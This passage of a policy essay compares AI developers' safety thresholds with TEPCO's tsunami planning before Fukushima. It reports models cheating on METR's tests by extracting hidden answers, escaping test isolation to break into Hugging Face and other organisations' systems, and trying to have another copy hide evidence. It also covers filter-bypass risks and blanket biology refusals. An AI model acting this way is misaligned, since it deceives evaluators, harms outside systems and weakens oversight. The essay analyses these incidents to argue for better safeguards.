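For automated AI research, there is at least a numerical benchmark. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems its staff had solved, and that a model able to replace its researchers should reach about 85%. This gap is less comfortable than it looks. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%, and nobody can tell from a gap in percentage points how many months of progress it represents.

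Anthropic did add a margin in practice when it released Opus 5.5 with extra restrictions on biology research that could be used for good or harm, even though it had judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It added this protection while the question was still open, whereas TEPCO in 2008 kept its existing protection while specialists studied the higher tsunami.

#### What happens if the limit is passed?

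Anthropic lists several layers of protection: automated filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive, controls on who can get an exemption, rewards for people who report weaknesses, threat intelligence, a rapid response to new ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

Threat intelligence may catch what the filters miss, but several layers work only while the model runs on systems that Anthropic controls. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, could run it without the filters, the exemption rules or the rapid response. Theft would therefore be a common cause of failure, as the flood was for the generators and switchboards at Fukushima Daiichi.

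Safety layers can also be missing without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous users, so the danger was probably smaller than the 133 million figure suggests. But any safety argument that assumed the filters were on everywhere was wrong for those 11 months.

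Anthropic also writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has passed a threshold if the safeguards needed beyond that threshold already exist. That saves effort, but it makes safety depend on the safeguards working as described.

### When the scoring rule moves the estimate

A single assumption can decide the result of an outside test. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

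Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
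| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. They differ so much partly because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results, and the curve has to extend past the longest tasks. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^0.8)

*h* is the time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. If the model succeeds on 57% of eight-hour tasks, *h* is about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises that rate to 94%, *h* is about 250 hours. The horizon grows by a factor of 22 although the success rate less than doubles.

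At Fukushima, newer seabed and tide data raised the calculated tsunami height by 0.4 metres, while assuming a different earthquake raised it by 3 to 4 metres at the shore. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule, much as TEPCO's 145 simulations covered the uncertainty for one list of earthquakes. Both of the other estimates fall outside METR's interval.

The parallel is imperfect because a tsunami has one true height, while METR's rules measure different things. The first rule measures what Sol can do by permitted means, and the last measures what it can do by any means available. The first better predicts how useful the model is to an honest employer. The last also matters for judging danger, since a model that can find a hidden answer may be good at finding weaknesses elsewhere.

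METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, although the scores came from the developer and the trend is a reliable guide only if it continues. METR also published all three estimates, whereas TEPCO left its highest results out of the study it presented in November 2010.

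### A containment assumption that failed

Developers often test dangerous abilities with some safeguards reduced and rely on an isolated environment to prevent harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

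Isolation was in effect the design basis of the test, because it made the reduced safeguards acceptable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a second layer of protection but did not have it in place where it was testing the most dangerous abilities.

OpenAI had warnings before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report says the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several signs of models breaking out of test environments and failed to act on others. Such signs are easier to recognise afterwards, but this account is more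 credible than an outside critic's because it comes from the company's own report.

TEPCO's 2008 warning was a calculation, and its managers could doubt the earthquake it assumed, whereas OpenAI's warnings were things its models had already done. OpenAI had only weeks to respond, compared with almost three years for TEPCO, but closing a gap in a test environment takes much less time than building a breakwater.

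METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis of the incident in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. This period included many of the key events but left out most of the two months in which an earlier response could have prevented the breach.

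### Two readings of Fukushima

One reading of Fukushima is that a short, quiet earthquake record misled everyone. Four centuries without a large earthquake off Fukushima were weak evidence against one that comes every thousand years, and seismologists had pointed out before 2011 that the largest earthquakes may be missing from the record of any trench. On this view, planners should base the limit on theory about what is possible. They should assume a magnitude 9 earthquake at any trench long enough to produce one, and anyone who wants to assume less should have to prove their case.

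The argument is even stronger for AI. The record is about three years long, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A model's record may also be quiet because the model hides its misbehaviour, whereas a geological fault does not behave differently when it is monitored. METR noticed that Sol reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI's incident reports included attempts by the model to have another copy hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

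The other reading is that there were warnings. Geologists had found sand from the Jogan tsunami 6 km from the plant, HERP had warned of a trench earthquake, and TEPCO had calculated tsunami heights metres above its pumps. These warnings involved earthquakes of magnitude 8.2 to 8.4, so TEPCO could have acted on them without predicting a magnitude 9 earthquake, but it did not decide to act before the evidence was complete.

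Theory was also unreliable in this case. It had suggested that a magnitude 9 earthquake off Sumatra was unlikely until one happened in 2004, and TEPCO relied on it to explain why no large earthquakes had been recorded off Fukushima. A limit based on theory can be wrong if the theory is wrong, and theories about advanced AI are newer and less tested than theories about earthquakes.

Recent AI incidents support this reading too. OpenAI's models broke out of test environments before they reached Hugging Face. Developers can also observe attempted misuse directly. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These cases show that the threat scenario is not purely imaginary, though they do not show how close anyone came to a weapon.

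The second reading fits Fukushima better, because the evidence available in 2008 justified protecting the plant. But that evidence depended partly on theory. HERP inferred from three earthquakes that similar ones could occur anywhere along the trench, because the plate boundary had the same structure throughout. Without that inference, TEPCO would have had no trench earthquake to simulate.

For AI, the better reading depends on the hazard. Escapes from test environments start small, so a developer that investigates each one can learn before a serious one happens. A new engineered pathogen might give no such warning, and there is no earlier release to study, as there was with the sand left by past tsunamis. The provisional limit then has to be based on theory, and developers should relax it in response to test results only if the tests could have detected the danger. TEPCO's three southern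 boreholes did not meet that standard, because any tsunami sand there could easily have disappeared.

### Where worst-case reasoning stops

A safety limit based on the worst that is possible has no obvious stopping point, since someone can always imagine something worse. Geology limits how large a tsunami can be, but there is no agreed limit on the harm AI could cause, so the same reasoning could justify blocking almost any use of it.

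Wide safety margins have already blocked harmless uses of AI. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it could not easily separate dangerous research from ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut these blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

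If one biology query in a million is malicious and a filter blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, it blocks about 50,000 legitimate queries for each malicious one it receives. Cutting those blocks by 85% still leaves 7,500. These numbers are invented, but when threats are rare, a filter with even a low error rate blocks many legitimate queries for each malicious one, and some of those would come from people working on vaccines.

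The objection defeats any rule that tells developers to prepare for the worst thing they can imagine, but it is weaker against a wide margin with an end date. Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards of Opus 5.5 while it works on false positives. Such a margin allows time to gather evidence, though commercial pressure may lead a developer to narrow it before the evidence justifies doing so. Outsiders can tell whether a developer narrowed its margin because of evidence or commercial pressure only if it publishes what it learned.

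The European stress tests looked for each plant's cliff edges instead of the worst possible flood, which suggests another way to limit the analysis. An AI developer can similarly look for the points where a small increase in ability, or the failure of one safeguard, would cause much larger harm, and focus most of its effort there.

### Where the analogy fails

Tsunamis above a given height occur at some frequency, even if estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred, but an AI catastrophe has no recurrence rate to estimate because it has never happened and the conditions for it keep changing. Society can therefore use a target such as one in 10,000 per year to state how safe it wants a model to be, but no test can confirm that a model meets it.

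The hazard from AI also changes much faster than the hazard from tsunamis. The Japan Trench was about as dangerous in 2011 as in 1966, and only the estimates of the danger had changed. AI developers release more capable models every few months. If the annual chance of a disaster started at 0.1% and doubled every year, the total over five years would be about 3%, against 0.5% if the chance stayed the same. A review every ten years is reasonable for floods but would be too infrequent for AI.

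Some AI hazards change in response to defences. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Unlike a tsunami, an attacker looks for gaps in the defences, so a tested filter can become weaker even if the developer changes nothing. For the same reason, the historical frequency of attacks is a poor guide to future risk.

AI developers also create the hazard themselves. TEPCO could not make the earthquake smaller, but an AI company can delay a model, restrict access to it or decide not to train it. This makes the prudent choice easier in principle, but it also means competition can increase the hazard, which it could not do for tsunamis.

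The main advantage AI developers have is feedback. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that the company had searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. TEPCO changed little in the more than 11 years between the Blayais flood and the Fukushima accident.

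Fast feedback helps only if someone checks it. Anthropic already had its incidents on record but found them only after another company's accident. Mowshowitz cites this as evidence against the claim that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a seriously misaligned model.

### An AI counterpart of FLEX

FLEX planners assume that a plant has lost power and cooling, whatever the cause. An AI developer could likewise assume that a model is more capable than its tests showed or has left its test environment, and plan the first hours of its response. Staff would need to see what the model is doing, stop it, cut off its access to other systems and warn the people it has affected.

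The last step did not go smoothly in July 2026. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible for the attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI's plan of action includes stricter confinement, more monitoring, regular security tests and a centralised process for responding to incidents. Most of these measures prevent or detect an escape. The centralised process is the closest to FLEX, and it would be more convincing with timed drills like those in which American plant operators must show that crews can meet each deadline.

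Commissioner Baran's objection to the American rule, that emergency equipment has to survive the emergency it is meant for, also applies to AI. OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, so monitoring and shutdown controls that run on the same infrastructure could fail at the same time as the containment. A developer should keep them on separate systems that the model under test cannot reach. Separating them would cost about the same whether the model is slightly or vastly more capable than expected.

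FLEX works because every reactor needs the same few things after any accident, but AI harms have no such common remedy. Nobody can recall stolen model weights or a weapon design that has already got out. In those cases, the counterparts to portable pumps are measures such as vaccines, disease surveillance and screening of orders by DNA manufacturers, and these are mostly outside the AI developer's control.

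Anthropic tests whether its models can evade that screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company doubts that the result is good evidence of whether the designs would work, and it plans to drop the test from future cards. The doubts are reasonable, but Anthropic should replace the test with a better one, because screening would matter most if a model's other safeguards had failed.

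### Who could compel a revised limit

TEPCO's estimates rose while its licence stayed at 3.1 metres, because NISA lacked the power to change it and did not ask for the calculations. AI developers can change their limits whenever they like. This flexibility is useful while knowledge is improving, but it also lets them loosen limits. Mowshowitz expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold. He would prefer companies to honour a limit even when they think the case should not count, and to make it much harder to change rules in response to a pending event.

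Outside reviewers have some influence. In May 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines the review anticipated. But reviewers depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post about Sol before publication. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

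Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can request an external review of the risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report. According to Anthropic's change log, the company's policy lets different reviewers examine different unredacted sections, as long as somebody sees each part. This makes it easier to find experts and protect secrets. But at TEPCO, civil engineers knew about the tsunami risk and other departments knew about the switchboards, so at least one reviewer should see the whole argument.

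A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them set the thresholds. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand that a company reduce a serious systemic risk from a general-purpose model, and to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers were due to start in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them. The Act does not give the Commission an equivalent of a design tsunami, which would be an agreed number that a company must recalculate when the evidence changes.

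Regulators could start without agreeing on that number by following the example of the NRC's 2012 letters, which made every plant operator recalculate its hazards and submit the result. A regulator could require each AI developer to repeat its tests on a fixed schedule, report the results under every reasonable scoring rule, as METR did for Sol, and have an outside group choose some of the tests. Outside selection would address the problem at Hamaoka, where Chubu Electric chose which of its simulations the regulator saw.
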